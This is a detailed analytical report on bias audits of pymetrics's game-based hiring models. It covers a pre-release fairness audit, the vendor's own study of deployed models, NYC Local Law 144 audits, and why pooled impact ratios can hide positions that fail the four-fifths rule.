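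The audit also did not cover models that pymetrics customized. A client could have pymetrics change which groups it tested or replace the four-fifths rule with another standard. The auditors also did not examine how pymetrics rechecked its models after release.

### Why a model that passed could fail later

Pooling explains why pymetrics's overall figures looked acceptable, but not why 82 positions failed for Black applicants, because pymetrics was supposed to test each model separately before any applicant saw it. On the Stanford-led study's website, Bommasani and colleagues link to the Northeastern paper as earlier work that found little adverse impact because it studied all of the vendor's data together. In fact, the auditors did not pool the data. In their paper, Bommasani and colleagues correctly say that this kind of audit cannot measure outcomes after release.

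Luck in the bias test can explain only a little of the gap at the positions that failed for Black applicants. The software used the bias group to choose among many candidate models, so the chosen model's measured ratio was probably slightly too high. But the bias group in the audited project had 10,786 players, roughly 2,150 per racial group. At that size, the standard error of a ratio near 0.8 is about 0.03. A model with a true ratio of 0.77 could easily have passed, but one with a ratio of 0.6 was very unlikely to. At the positions that failed for Black applicants, the average gap was 29 percentage points. If the most-selected group's rate was 70%, the ratio would be about 0.59. Even if that rate was 100%, the ratio would be only 0.71.

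The most likely explanation is that the applicants differed from the people in the bias group, since a model's impact ratio depends partly on who takes the test. For example, a model might pass 60% of recent graduates and 40% of experienced workers, whatever their race. In the bias group, half the members of each race are recent graduates, so both races pass at 50% and the ratio is 1. But the employer recruits at mostly white universities, so recent graduates make up 80% of its white applicants and only 20% of its Black applicants. The same model then fails because it passes 56% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.79.

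The auditors saw this risk and wrote that they could not directly audit whether the bias group resembled real job seekers. pymetrics told them that it drew the group from more than 600,000 past players and matched it for language, device and occasionally region. That list doesn't include occupation, and if pymetrics didn't match for it, models for financial analysts and warehouse workers may have been tested on much the same population.

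pymetrics gave the auditors some reassurance. The bias group included players from 191 countries, about 40% of them in the United States, and the company had built models for 16 of the 23 major occupational groups. This suggests a varied bias group, but a varied group can still look nothing like the applicants for one particular job. A bias group with members from 191 countries may even be a worse match for an employer hiring in a single city.

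The bias group also included only people who answered the questions about race and gender. pymetrics reported that over 75% of players did, and in an internal study of four clients, it found that willingness to answer did not vary much between demographic groups. Yet only about 40% of the applicants in the Stanford-led data have a recorded race. pymetrics's figure presumably leaves out applicants to employers that did not let it ask. If so, the bias group included no applicants to those employers.

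The recommendation rates may also indicate that real applicants differed from the past players who served as the reference population. Bommasani and colleagues at one point call the scores percentiles. If they are percentiles among past players, about half of those players would have scored above the 0.5 cutoff. For the average position, 58.2% of applicants did, which would mean that applicants scored higher. This inference depends on what the scores mean, however, and the paper also calls them probabilities.

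All of this is inference, because nobody has published a comparison between the bias group and the applicants at the failing positions. Some of those positions may have used customized models that were never put through the standard test. Others may have used models from before summer 2020, since the data begin in December 2018 and the auditors made no claims about earlier practice. Each model also served about three positions on average, and one test before release could not represent three different sets of applicants equally well.

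### The promised checks on real applicants

pymetrics had an answer to this problem. It told the auditors that after release it would test each model again on the people who had actually applied, a practice called *back-testing*. If a model failed, the company would withdraw it and train a replacement on the newer data. The auditors considered this a reasonable remedy and wrote that their worry about the bias group was therefore valid only "up to a point." But they had not examined the back-testing, so they were relying on the company's word for the step that mattered most.

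Accounts of how often the company did this vary. The auditors refer to annual back-testing in one place and continuous testing in another. In its white paper for customers, *Removing Bias from Talent Decisions with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), pymetrics promises "frequent checks" on real applicants because, as it rightly says, the applicant pool can strongly affect the results.

pymetrics even had a suitable method on paper. Wilson and colleagues quote its written procedure for adverse impact testing, which begins by limiting the data to one position and location. It ends with an instruction to repeat the calculation for every other combination of position and location. This is close to what Bommasani and colleagues did years later.

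A yearly check of each position should have had enough data to catch many of the worst cases. The positions that failed for Black applicants drew nearly 490 Black applications each on average, or about 120 a year if they stayed open for all four years. If a position had 120 Black and 120 white applicants in one year, with recommendation rates of 31% and 60%, the $z$ statistic would be about 4.5, far above the 1.96 needed for significance. Many of the failing positions were smaller than average, but even with 30 applicants in each group the statistic would be about 2.3.

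Perhaps pymetrics ran its checks on pooled data despite its written procedure, or ran them less often than it promised. It may also have found some of the failures and replaced the models. The published results combine all four years, so a position with poor results in its first year could still count as failing after pymetrics had fixed the model. The company's internal records would show which of these happened, but later outside audits can't, because BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023 and 2025 editions) both postdate the last application in the study.

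### The dispute over independence

pymetrics publicized the audit in broader terms than its scope supports. Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring* reports Polli's description of it as a check that the company's tests "didn't produce a disparate impact on race or gender." The auditors had checked the procedure and seen full data for one model. In its white paper, pymetrics compares an AI audit to the safety tests a new car undergoes before anyone drives it. The comparison fits this audit well, since a car that passes can still fail on the road. Buyers may not have noticed the difference. Bana told Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that people tend to take it at face value when they read that a product has passed an audit.

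Critics doubted whether a company should pay for its own audit. The Markup (2021) questioned whether such audits make algorithms less biased or are "simply good PR." Ryan Carrier, who runs ForHumanity, which certifies AI auditors, told HR Brew that work like the pymetrics report was "a consulting gig" and not an audit. He wanted independent standards, certified auditors and no feedback to the company during the audit.

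The peer-reviewed paper drew particular attention because Polli and three of her employees were among its authors. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) lists pymetrics among its keywords and calls on the conference to do more about conflicts of interest than ask individual researchers to disclose their funding.

The auditors had expected the objection. They answered that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, few people could afford to do them, and that expecting graduate students to work for free would be exploitative. The payment terms and the secrecy about their tests were meant to protect their judgment. Wilson also signed an agreement not to work for pymetrics's competitors, and Northeastern University's *Algorithm Audits* discloses this agreement, the contract and the budget. The auditors state that pymetrics helped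 with the paper's background, design and discussion but did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results. The university adds that the audit team alone wrote the original report, and that one section was later removed because it contained proprietary details.

The two documents differ in one place, where the co-written paper is more favorable to pymetrics. In their own report, the auditors found that filling in missing data another way produced a model with a significantly better ratio at the 80th-percentile cutoff, though it recognized fewer of the client's employees. A different method matched pymetrics's model on fairness and recognized slightly more of them. In the paper, the authors write that they could not find a model that outperformed pymetrics's in fairness or predictive performance, and they leave out the figures "for brevity." The differences are small, and the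 sentence may just be a careless summary, but someone who read only the paper would not learn that the alternatives had any advantages.

The audit missed the failing positions because its contract limited the auditors to testing before release, not because of the money or the shared authorship. An unpaid team working under the same contract would have missed them too. The Stanford-led team also had a contract with pymetrics, but it covered the scores of real applicants.

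## The vendor's own study of 60 deployed hiring models

pymetrics had already published results for real applicants when the Stanford-led team began its analysis. Sara Kassir, Lewis Baker, Jackson Dolphin and Frida Polli, all current or former employees of the company, reported in the journal *AI and Ethics* in 2023 that Black candidates passed its models at 93% of the white rate on average. Bommasani and colleagues set out to re-examine this result. They describe it as an aggregate across all applications, whatever the position or employer, but the pymetrics researchers did not calculate it that way. They worked out a ratio for each model and then averaged the ratios. The spread they report suggests that about one model in ten fell below 0.8 for Black candidates.

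### The test that the software replaces

The pymetrics researchers argue that a machine-learning hiring model should be judged by whether it does better than the standardized test it replaces, and that critics use the wrong comparison. Large employers have screened applicants with such tests for decades. The researchers cite a 2021 survey of mostly large North American employers, 65% of which used them. Kelly Trindel, also of pymetrics, has instead compared hiring software with human recruiters, citing an experiment in which applicants with white-sounding names got 50% more interview requests than equally qualified Black applicants.

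By the 1960s about 80% of US employers used standardized tests, and white applicants passed most of them at higher rates. Under Title VII, employers could look for a test with a smaller gap or justify the one they had. Psychologists tried for some years to build fairer tests, but the effort had faded by the mid-1970s. Employers put their money into validating the old tests, which made them easier to defend in court.

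The profession came to believe it could do little else. *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data* (Rottman, 2023) describes the *diversity-validity dilemma*, in which the tests that best predict job performance also tend to have the most adverse impact. The standard example is a cognitive ability test, which measures general reasoning, like an IQ test.

Psychologists express the gap between two groups' average scores in standard deviations and call it $d$. If scores follow bell curves, as in the earlier example, and an employer passes a share $s$ of white applicants, then

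$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(s) - d\right)}{s}$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. For cognitive tests, the pymetrics researchers take a Black-white $d$ of 0.99 from a 2008 review. An employer that passes half of its white applicants would then pass only 16% of its Black applicants, a ratio of 0.32. For work sample tests, in which applicants do a piece of the actual job, $d$ is 0.52 and the ratio is 0.60. A cognitive test gets above 0.8 only if the employer passes more than 90% of white applicants, and at that point it is hardly screening anyone.

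The researchers blame the dilemma partly on how psychologists built their tests. Test designers picked a few traits from established theory, tried to predict performance as well as possible and treated racial gaps as an afterthought. Software can build hundreds of versions of a test and keep one that predicts well and meets the four-fifths rule. It can also look for traits that help in one job and not in another, such as being quicker to notice contrasts than similarities, which is neither better nor worse in general. In *Cognitive Science as a New People Science for the Future of Work*, Polli, Kassir and colleagues (2021) had already argued that employers should move away from résumés, IQ tests and personality questionnaires, because these depend heavily on an applicant's demographic identity and social position.

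### What the researchers measured

Twenty-six North American employers commissioned the 60 models over 18 months in 2019 and 2020. Finance was the largest industry, at 40%, and the most common roles were in business and financial operations (28%) and office support (23%). The models screened an average of about 7,000 candidates each and recommended those who scored above the 50th percentile. Candidates gave their race and gender in a voluntary exit survey, which 85% of them answered on average.

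| Comparison | Models | Candidates | Average ratio | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black to white | 52 | 392,448 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| Hispanic to white | 56 | 404,952 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Female to male | 60 | 412,219 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Colorblindness version to standard | 17 | 59,604 | 1.06 | 0.14 |
| Dyslexia version to standard | 18 | 189,557 | 1.01 | 0.10 |
| ADHD version to standard | 44 | 347,959 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

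The last three rows compare candidates who asked for games adapted to a disability with those who did not. The researchers left a model out of a comparison if the smaller group made up less than 2% of its candidates, which removed eight of the 60 models from the Black-white row.

These averages are far above the benchmarks for older tests. By the formula above, if half of white candidates pass, a ratio of 0.93 corresponds to a $d$ of about 0.09, which is less than a tenth of the gap on a cognitive test.

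### What the average of 0.93 hides

The researchers call their averages "minority-weighted." The natural reading is that a model counts for more if more members of the minority group went through it:

$$\text{average ratio} = \frac{\sum_j n_j r_j}{\sum_j n_j}$$

Here $r_j$ is the Black-white ratio for model $j$, and $n_j$ is the number of Black candidates it screened. This is an average of separate ratios, not a pooled ratio.

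Bommasani and colleagues therefore describe the method incorrectly, and the press repeated the error. Fortune reported that pymetrics had pooled all its applicants and outcomes across employers and positions, and HR Dive contrasted the new study with earlier work on aggregated data. The pymetrics researchers even gave separate ratios for families of related jobs. A typesetting error spoiled one of the tables of these ratios in the first version, according to Kassir, Baker and Dolphin (2023), in *Publisher Correction*.

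The Stanford-led team's main complaint still holds, because the pymetrics researchers did not publish the 52 individual ratios or say how many were below 0.8. An average can hide a job with a ratio below 0.8, just as a pooled ratio can.

The standard deviation does give some idea of the spread. For the Black-white comparison, 0.8 is 1.3 standard deviations below the average. If the ratios followed a bell curve, a little under 10% would fall below that line, or about five of the 52 models. The curve is an assumption, and very different sets of ratios would produce the same two published figures. For simplicity, these examples give every model equal weight:

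| Invented set of 52 models | Average | Standard deviation | Models below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 at 0.83 and 26 at 1.03 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 5 at 0.62 and 47 at 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 5 |

At the extreme, about 19 of the models could have been just below 0.8. Chance also accounts for some of the spread. For example, a model with 7,000 candidates, 2% of them Black, has only 140 Black candidates, so its ratio has a standard error of about 0.08.

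*Gender equity in hiring*, a study of another vendor, suggests that the bell-curve estimate is reasonable. It covers 208 models that score personality, and gives both the averages and the number of models below 0.8. The same method would predict about eight failing models, and 11 failed, eight of them for women and three for men. The lowest ratio was 0.71. Pymetrics could have reported its own counts in a few sentences, as this study did.

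The pymetrics averages for Hispanic candidates and for women are higher and the spreads much smaller, so probably few or no models failed for these groups. The Stanford-led study later found the same pattern, with many more positions failing for Black applicants than for Hispanic applicants or women. The estimate of one model in ten is close to that study's 10.6% of positions, but this is partly a coincidence because the two studies used different samples and definitions of failure.

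The pymetrics researchers needed all 52 ratios to calculate their average. So for these models, people at the company had run the kind of check on real applicants that pymetrics promised its auditors in 2020, and they would have seen any ratio below 0.8. The researchers offer their data on "reasonable request," and the 52 ratios would show how many models failed.

### Differences from the Stanford-led study

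The pymetrics study has no results for Asian candidates because, the researchers say, they could study only groups that employers commonly record and that consistently make up at least 2% of applicants. This explanation is weak, because Asian candidates are the largest racial group in the Stanford-led data. Those data include jobs in Asia, but Asian candidates are unlikely to have made up less than 2% of applicants for North American finance and computing jobs. A later audit summary from Harver does include them, with an impact ratio of 0.914. The omission matters because 47 positions in the Stanford-led study failed for Asian applicants.

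The closest counterpart to the vendor's 0.93 in the Stanford-led study is the average ratio of 0.839 for Black applicants. Part of the difference comes from the comparison group. pymetrics compared Black candidates with white candidates, so a job where Black candidates did better had a ratio above 1 and pulled the average up. The Stanford-led study compared each group with the group selected at the highest rate, so its ratios could not exceed 1, and even white applicants averaged 0.962. Dividing 0.839 by 0.962 gives about 0.87, so the choice of comparison group may explain roughly a third of the difference.

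The two studies also divided the applications differently. pymetrics calculated one ratio per model, while the Stanford-led team calculated one per position. If a model served several positions, the vendor's ratio might not show a failure at one of them.

The rest of the difference may come from the choice of jobs. The Stanford-led data cover far more models, two more years and many countries. The 26 employers in the vendor's study must also have let pymetrics ask candidates about race, since 85% of them answered. Such employers may choose more carefully which employees they use to train a model.

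### Whether the comparison with older tests holds

The Stanford-led findings weaken the vendor's argument less than they weaken its average. At the positions that failed for Black applicants, the average gap was 29 percentage points. The pymetrics researchers' benchmarks put the gap at 34 points for a cognitive test that passes half of white applicants, and at 20 points for a work sample test. So even the failing positions were, on average, no worse than a cognitive test, and the great majority of pymetrics's positions were probably much better. An employer that switched from a cognitive test to the games would most likely have reduced its racial gap.

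But the pymetrics researchers do not report what the 26 employers used before. A firm that had previously relied on interviews or résumés would need a different benchmark. They also acknowledge that the older tests' results come from different applicants. A direct comparison would require giving both tests to the same people.

The researchers' claim to have escaped the dilemma is weaker, because it requires the models to predict job performance as well as narrow the gap. They write that using only models that are both fair and accurate is "itself a refutation of the fairness/validity dilemma." To measure accuracy, they trained each model on 80% of an employer's sample of successful employees and checked whether it could identify the other 20%. Employers defined success, and pymetrics encouraged them to use hard figures such as sales revenue. A model can pass this check by relying on anything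 the chosen employees have in common, whether or not it helps them do the job. The researchers call for studies of how well such models predict performance after hiring.

Other psychologists have found that the dilemma is less severe than the profession believed. The usual measure of a test's validity is the correlation between its scores and job performance, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for perfect prediction. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, explain that earlier researchers over-corrected for the fact that employers only see the performance of people they hire. Without this error, the validity of cognitive tests drops from 0.51 to 0.31, and it is 0.23 in studies from this century. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, have the highest validity, at 0.42, though the results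 vary widely between studies.

This supports pymetrics's criticism of cognitive tests, but it also gives employers an alternative to machine learning. When Sackett and colleagues dropped the cognitive test from a combination of six common selection methods, validity fell only from 0.61 to 0.56 on the new figures, compared with a fall from 0.66 to 0.46 on the old ones. An employer can therefore narrow its racial gap with little loss of validity by combining ordinary methods without a cognitive test, although structured interviews are hard to run for thousands of applicants. Games would be more practical at that scale, but Sackett and colleagues were still waiting for enough evidence to compare their validity with that of older tests.

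Building fairness into a model may also have a cost that an impact ratio does not reveal. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning*, examine *predictive bias*, which exists when the same score goes with different job performance in different groups. They test for it with the equation

$$Y = b_0 + b_1 f + b_2 G + b_3 fG + \varepsilon$$

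where $Y$ is job performance, $f$ is the model's score, $G$ is 1 for the minority group and 0 for the majority, and $\varepsilon$ is random error. The model has predictive bias if $b_2$ or $b_3$ is not zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a fairness requirement forces a model to change, the new model will almost always have this bias, even if none of its inputs did.

The model can't see an applicant's race but still has to raise one group's pass rate, so it favors people whose answers look typical of that group. A Black applicant whose answers look more like those of white applicants then loses points, and a strong applicant may miss a recommendation the original model would have given. Nobody has shown that this happened at pymetrics, whose models learned to recognize chosen employees and did not predict performance directly.

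The pymetrics researchers reject predictive bias as a test of fairness because it assumes that an employer's performance records are accurate. If prejudiced supervisors rate Black employees too low, a hiring model that reproduces their ratings will look unbiased. This objection is strong when supervisors rate performance, but weaker for sales figures and the other hard measures that pymetrics itself preferred.

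## The New York City bias audit that pymetrics passed in 2023

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 has required employers to have certain hiring software audited for bias every year and to publish the results. In an audit under this law, the firm BABL AI gave pymetrics's games an overall verdict of "PASS" on June 29, 2023. The audit used figures from applications in 2022, the last year in the Stanford-led data. pymetrics had combined these figures across employers and jobs, so they could not show whether any single job failed the four-fifths rule.

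### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to *automated employment decision tools*. These tools use machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI to score, classify or recommend people, and "substantially assist or replace" an employer's judgment. The law covers hiring and promotion for jobs in the city and for remote jobs associated with an office there, according to DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144*. A tool that only screens applicants at an early stage can count, even if a person makes the final choice. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) notes that calculators, spreadsheets and junk email filters don't count.

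The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines "substantially assist or replace" narrowly. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way.

Whether the law applies depends on how each employer uses the software. An employer that rejects everyone pymetrics doesn't recommend would need an audit, but one that gives the recommendation and the résumé equal weight would not. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, with "unfettered discretion," according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024).

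### What the auditor calculates and the employer publishes

The auditor must be independent, which excludes anyone who helped develop or distribute the tool, works for the employer or vendor during the audit, or has a financial interest in either. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two, such as Asian women. If a tool scores applicants without selecting anyone, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of selection rates. The auditor must also report how many people had no recorded race or sex, and may leave out the impact ratio for any category with less than 2% of the data.

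The employer posts a summary on its website and can't keep using the tool once the latest audit is more than a year old. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least 10 business days before using it, though a general notice on its careers page is enough. The notice has to explain how to request an alternative process, but the rules don't require the employer to grant the request. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) overstates this protection by describing it as a right to "opt out".

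Employers can be fined up to $1,500 per violation per day for skipping the audit, the summary or the notice. A bad audit result doesn't lead to a fine, because neither the law nor the rules set a minimum impact ratio.

In one of the department's own examples, an employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit." The impact ratios are 0.78 for Black applicants, 0.65 for Asian applicants, 0.58 for white applicants and 0.33 for Asian women. Some of these groups are so small that the ratios mean little statistically. Still, the department invented the numbers, and it did not suggest that the employer should investigate or stop using the tool.

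### How the rules let employers merge their data

In the department's other example, an employer wants to screen résumés for a job posting and asks the vendor for a bias audit. The vendor gives an independent auditor data it has collected from several employers. The auditor produces one set of tables covering about 2,600 applicants, in which the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. The tables contain no separate results for the employer or the job it wants to fill.

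An employer that has already used the tool can rely on an audit that combines several employers' data only if it contributes its own. The rules set no minimum contribution, and an employer new to the tool doesn't have to contribute any data.

Bommasani and colleagues read the résumé example as an apparent instruction to merge all the data, and say this may contradict their recommendation to measure each position separately. But the rules are worded more loosely. The data "may be from one or more employers," and the required calculations are only a minimum, so pymetrics could have published a table for every job without breaking any rule. It had little reason to, since the merged table was enough to comply and separate tables could have revealed failing results for some jobs.

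### What BABL AI examined

Harver, which by then owned pymetrics, arranged the audit on behalf of its clients. It had told HR Brew that it would provide the impact ratios for its soft-skills assessments (*How recruiting software company Harver is adjusting to the NYC AI law*). The media company Paramount posted the audit report on its website. The report combined the games' results for applicants to all of pymetrics's New York clients, so Paramount's applicants could not see the results for Paramount alone.

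pymetrics carried out the testing itself in April 2023. BABL AI then inspected documents and samples of the data, interviewed employees and watched some of the procedures. In the department's résumé example, the auditor receives the data and conducts the audit, but the rules don't specify how much an auditor must see or check. Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), use the law as a case study of this problem. It leaves auditors to decide how to get access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

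The data covered every model that pymetrics used in 2022, for employers that had a presence in New York City and demographic data on their applicants. A score of 50 or more out of 100 counted as a recommendation, which is equivalent to the cutoff of 0.5 in the Stanford-led study. These were the main results:

| Group | Applicants | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 161,030 | 55.4% | 1.000 |
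| Hispanic or Latino | 48,690 | 53.8% | 0.971 |
| Asian | 167,715 | 50.8% | 0.917 |
| Black | 55,127 | 50.7% | 0.915 |
| White women | 64,384 | 59.8% | 1.000 |
| Black women | 28,048 | 56.3% | 0.942 |
| Black men | 22,893 | 53.0% | 0.887 |
| Asian men | 94,994 | 52.4% | 0.877 |
| Asian women | 67,930 | 52.1% | 0.871 |

The first four rows compare each group with white applicants, and the others compare each group with white women.

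The audit's pooled ratios are close to those in the Stanford-led study, and the two datasets probably include many of the same people. The study covers about 154,600 applications from Black applicants over four years, and the audit covers 55,127 Black applicants for 2022 alone. But the study doesn't break down its failing positions by year or employer, so it is unclear how many of them were in the audit's data.

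Pooling results across employers could have hidden even an extreme result at one of them. Suppose 5,000 of the Black applicants had applied to a single employer, and pymetrics's model had recommended none of them instead of the roughly 2,500 it would have recommended at the average rate. The pooled ratio for Black applicants would have fallen from 0.915 to about 0.83, and the tool would still have met the four-fifths rule.

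The audit could pool results from many models because BABL AI treated the whole platform as one tool. It called the platform "the model," although it also wrote that pymetrics built a separate model for each employer and role. The law requires an audit of each tool, so if each trained model had counted as a tool, pymetrics's clients would have needed an audit for each one.

The 2% rule also helped pymetrics pass. Native American women had the highest selection rate of any group, 66.7%, but BABL AI didn't use them as the comparison group because they made up less than 2% of the applicants. If it had, the ratios for Asian women, Asian men and Black men would all have been between 0.78 and 0.80. Those ratios are close enough to the 0.80 threshold for chance to matter, and the rules let auditors exclude small categories. But a 2% cutoff is a poor way to screen out unreliable numbers in a dataset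 this large. It excluded 729 Native American women, more than four times as many people as in the department's entire "culture fit" example.

### What "PASS" meant

BABL AI passed pymetrics in three areas: disparate impact measurement, governance and risk assessment. To pass the first, pymetrics had to define its data and groups, use suitable statistical tests and disclose its ratios. For governance, it had to name someone responsible for the risk of disparate impact, and for risk assessment, it had to show that it had considered how bias might arise. The auditor's formal opinion is that the testing and results were prepared in line with these criteria. BABL AI did not certify the model as "bias-free," which it listed as outside the audit's scope.

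Pymetrics could still have passed with a ratio below 0.8. The criteria require only that such a ratio have a "justification," which BABL AI defines as a compelling reason with moral as well as explanatory force.

In November 2025, BABL AI audited another Harver product, which scores applicants on personality, cognitive ability and job skills. It passed even though the ratio for men of two or more races was 0.75. The audit included only eight such men, so the low ratio is weak evidence of a problem. The good ratios are also weak evidence of fairness, because the gender analysis covered just 282 applicants and the tool recommended about 88% of them. Ratios are unlikely to fall below 0.8 when a tool recommends nearly everyone.

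A "PASS" from BABL AI is also less informative if no "FAIL" is ever published. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all the audits they could find under the law. They cite reports by BABL AI when describing an auditor that gave pass verdicts, and they found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool in any respect. Some clients may have fixed their tools before the audit was finished, or decided not to publish a bad result.

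Harver has overstated the verdict. pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, a guide to BABL AI's 2025 audit of the games, says the audit requirements ensure the tools are "fair and unbiased." In the audit attached to the guide, BABL AI again declines to certify the model as "bias-free." On the guide's own scale, a ratio between 0.8 and 0.9 is acceptable but is "evidence of bias that should be monitored." By that standard, the 2023 audit had found evidence of bias against Asian women, Asian men and Black men.

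### Figures that don't add up

The 2023 audit's tables contradict each other. Everyone in a race-and-gender row has a recorded gender, so those rows can't contain more men than the gender table does. But they do:

| | Gender table | Race-and-gender rows combined |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 197,821 | 237,416 |
| Women | 250,692 | 186,071 |
| Men's selection rate | 56.1% | 54.7% |
| Women's selection rate | 54.7% | 56.2% |

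In the department's résumé example, by contrast, the two sets of counts match exactly.

Someone may have swapped the labels "male" and "female" in the gender table. The race-and-gender rows would then include about 95% of the men and 94% of the women, and the rest would be people who gave their gender but not their race. The selection rates would also be consistent. Men also outnumber women in the Stanford-led data and in the 2025 audit. BABL AI doesn't explain the discrepancy, so a swap is only the most likely guess. It would leave the gender ratio at 0.975, but men would have the lower selection rate.

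A second discrepancy affects the results by race. The selection rate for all white applicants is 55.4%, which is lower than the rate for either white men (57.4%) or white women (59.8%). This is possible only if white applicants with no recorded gender had a much lower selection rate. The published rates imply that the models recommended almost none of these 8,286 applicants. The same pattern appears in every racial group and involves 19,839 people in total.

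It is hard to see why leaving out one's gender would have this effect. Perhaps the applicants who left it out never finished the games and pymetrics counted them as not recommended, but the audit doesn't discuss them. Without them, the ratio would be about 0.94 for Black applicants and 0.89 for Asian applicants, so the two groups would no longer be nearly tied.

Neither discrepancy brings a ratio close to 0.8. But they raise doubts about how carefully anyone checked the tables, since BABL AI said it aimed for reasonable assurance that the results were free of material misstatement. Unlike its 2023 criteria, BABL AI's 2025 criteria explicitly require evidence that the calculations are accurate.

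The audit also leaves out 200,486 applicants whose race and gender were unknown, a little under a third of the total. Gerchick and colleagues suggest a way to see how much such gaps could matter. If a group has $n$ known applicants, of whom the tool selected $k$, and $x$ more applicants might belong to it, then its true selection rate $s$ must satisfy

$$\frac{k}{n+x} \le s \le \frac{k+x}{n+x}$$

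The lower limit is the ratio if the tool rejected all the missing people, and the upper limit is the ratio if it selected them all. If every missing applicant in the pymetrics audit could be Black, the impact ratio for Black applicants could be anywhere from 0.20 to 1.61, a range too wide to be useful. It is more realistic to assume that Black people make up the same share of the missing applicants as of the known ones, or about 24,900 people. The range is then 0.63 to 1.19. The ratio would fall below 0.8 only if pymetrics's models had recommended about 30% or fewer of these missing Black applicants, compared with 51% of the known ones. That seems unlikely, but the audit can't rule it out.

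### Later audits and audits of single jobs

BABL AI's audit of July 17, 2025 covers the same games, using applications from 2024. pymetrics reports that Black applicants had the highest selection rate of the larger groups this time, at 59.0%. The ratios were 0.967 for white applicants, 0.918 for Hispanic applicants and 0.914 for Asian applicants.

This is a striking change for Black applicants, whose rate had been the lowest two years earlier. Harver may have improved the models or gained or lost clients, or the same clients may have attracted different applicants. The 2025 audit also pools its data, so it can't show which happened or whether any jobs still fail.

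No one appears to have published an audit of pymetrics broken down by position. For other tools, a few employers have posted audits that name a job. Gerchick and colleagues list audits posted by JetBlue for airport operations, Burlington for allocation analysts and Wells Fargo for bank tellers.

Even these audits may not show results for the job in the title. JetBlue, Burlington, Citizens and Pfizer all used tools from HireVue, the video-interview vendor. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in several of these companies' audits and concluded that the audits probably drew on the same underlying analyses. For 62% of all the audits they collected, they couldn't tell which job the tool was used for.

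### How the law has worked

Few employers have published an audit. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites a count of 19 in the law's first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues searched employers' websites and found 13 different audit reports, according to Gerchick and colleagues. Gerchick's team searched for hundreds of hours and, by early November 2024, had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. These covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500.

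The title *Null Compliance* refers to the difficulty of interpreting such low numbers. If an employer has no audit on its website, outsiders can't tell whether it is breaking the law, has decided that its software isn't covered, or doesn't use such software at all.

The published results look more reassuring when one counts individual ratios than when one counts whole audits. In Wright and colleagues' sample, 96% of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. The remaining 4% would be about 15 ratios, or more than one per report on average. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of their audits. Both findings can be true because one audit report can contain dozens of ratios.

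The rules allow invented or specially collected "test data" when there are too few real applicants for a statistically significant audit, and 16% of the audit reports used it. In at least one case, the auditor generated the scores with a random number function, which would produce roughly equal results for every group however biased the tool was in use.

The department did little to enforce the law. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective" after reviewing its work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the department mostly waited for complaints, many of which never reached it. The city's 311 hotline misrouted 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made about hiring tools.

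The department had also examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Department staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, ask for demonstrations of the tools. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, which Timko and Schmidt wrote for DCI Consulting, advises employers to prepare for stronger enforcement, as does DLA Piper. Both firms have a commercial interest in this advice, because DCI conducts these audits and DLA Piper advises employers on complying with the law.

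Stricter enforcement would probably produce more audits and more complete ones, but it wouldn't make employers report each job separately. That would take a rule change, which the city doesn't appear to have made in 2026. When Bommasani and colleagues posted their study in May, they noted that the city's guidance still did not address the difference between pooled and position-level ratios.

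## Applicants rejected everywhere they applied

A bias audit compares groups of applicants but doesn't track individuals across employers. Suppose four employers screen the same 100 people, and each employer's software recommends 60 of them. If the four decide independently, two or three people will fail all four screenings. If they all use the same model, 40 will fail all four. Each employer has the same selection rate in both cases and could have the same impact ratios, so auditing any one of them wouldn't reveal the difference.

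Bommasani and colleagues use the term *systemic rejection* for cases where the software recommends someone for none of the positions they apply for. This happened to 10% of the people who applied for four pymetrics positions and 4% of those who applied for ten, which is more than chance would produce. The law firm CMS, in *When hiring algorithms think alike* (2026), points out that accountability rules are poorly suited to this problem because they focus on individual employers. CMS exaggerates the finding when it writes that the same candidates fail everywhere, since nine in ten people with four applications got at least one recommendation.

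### The theory of algorithmic monoculture

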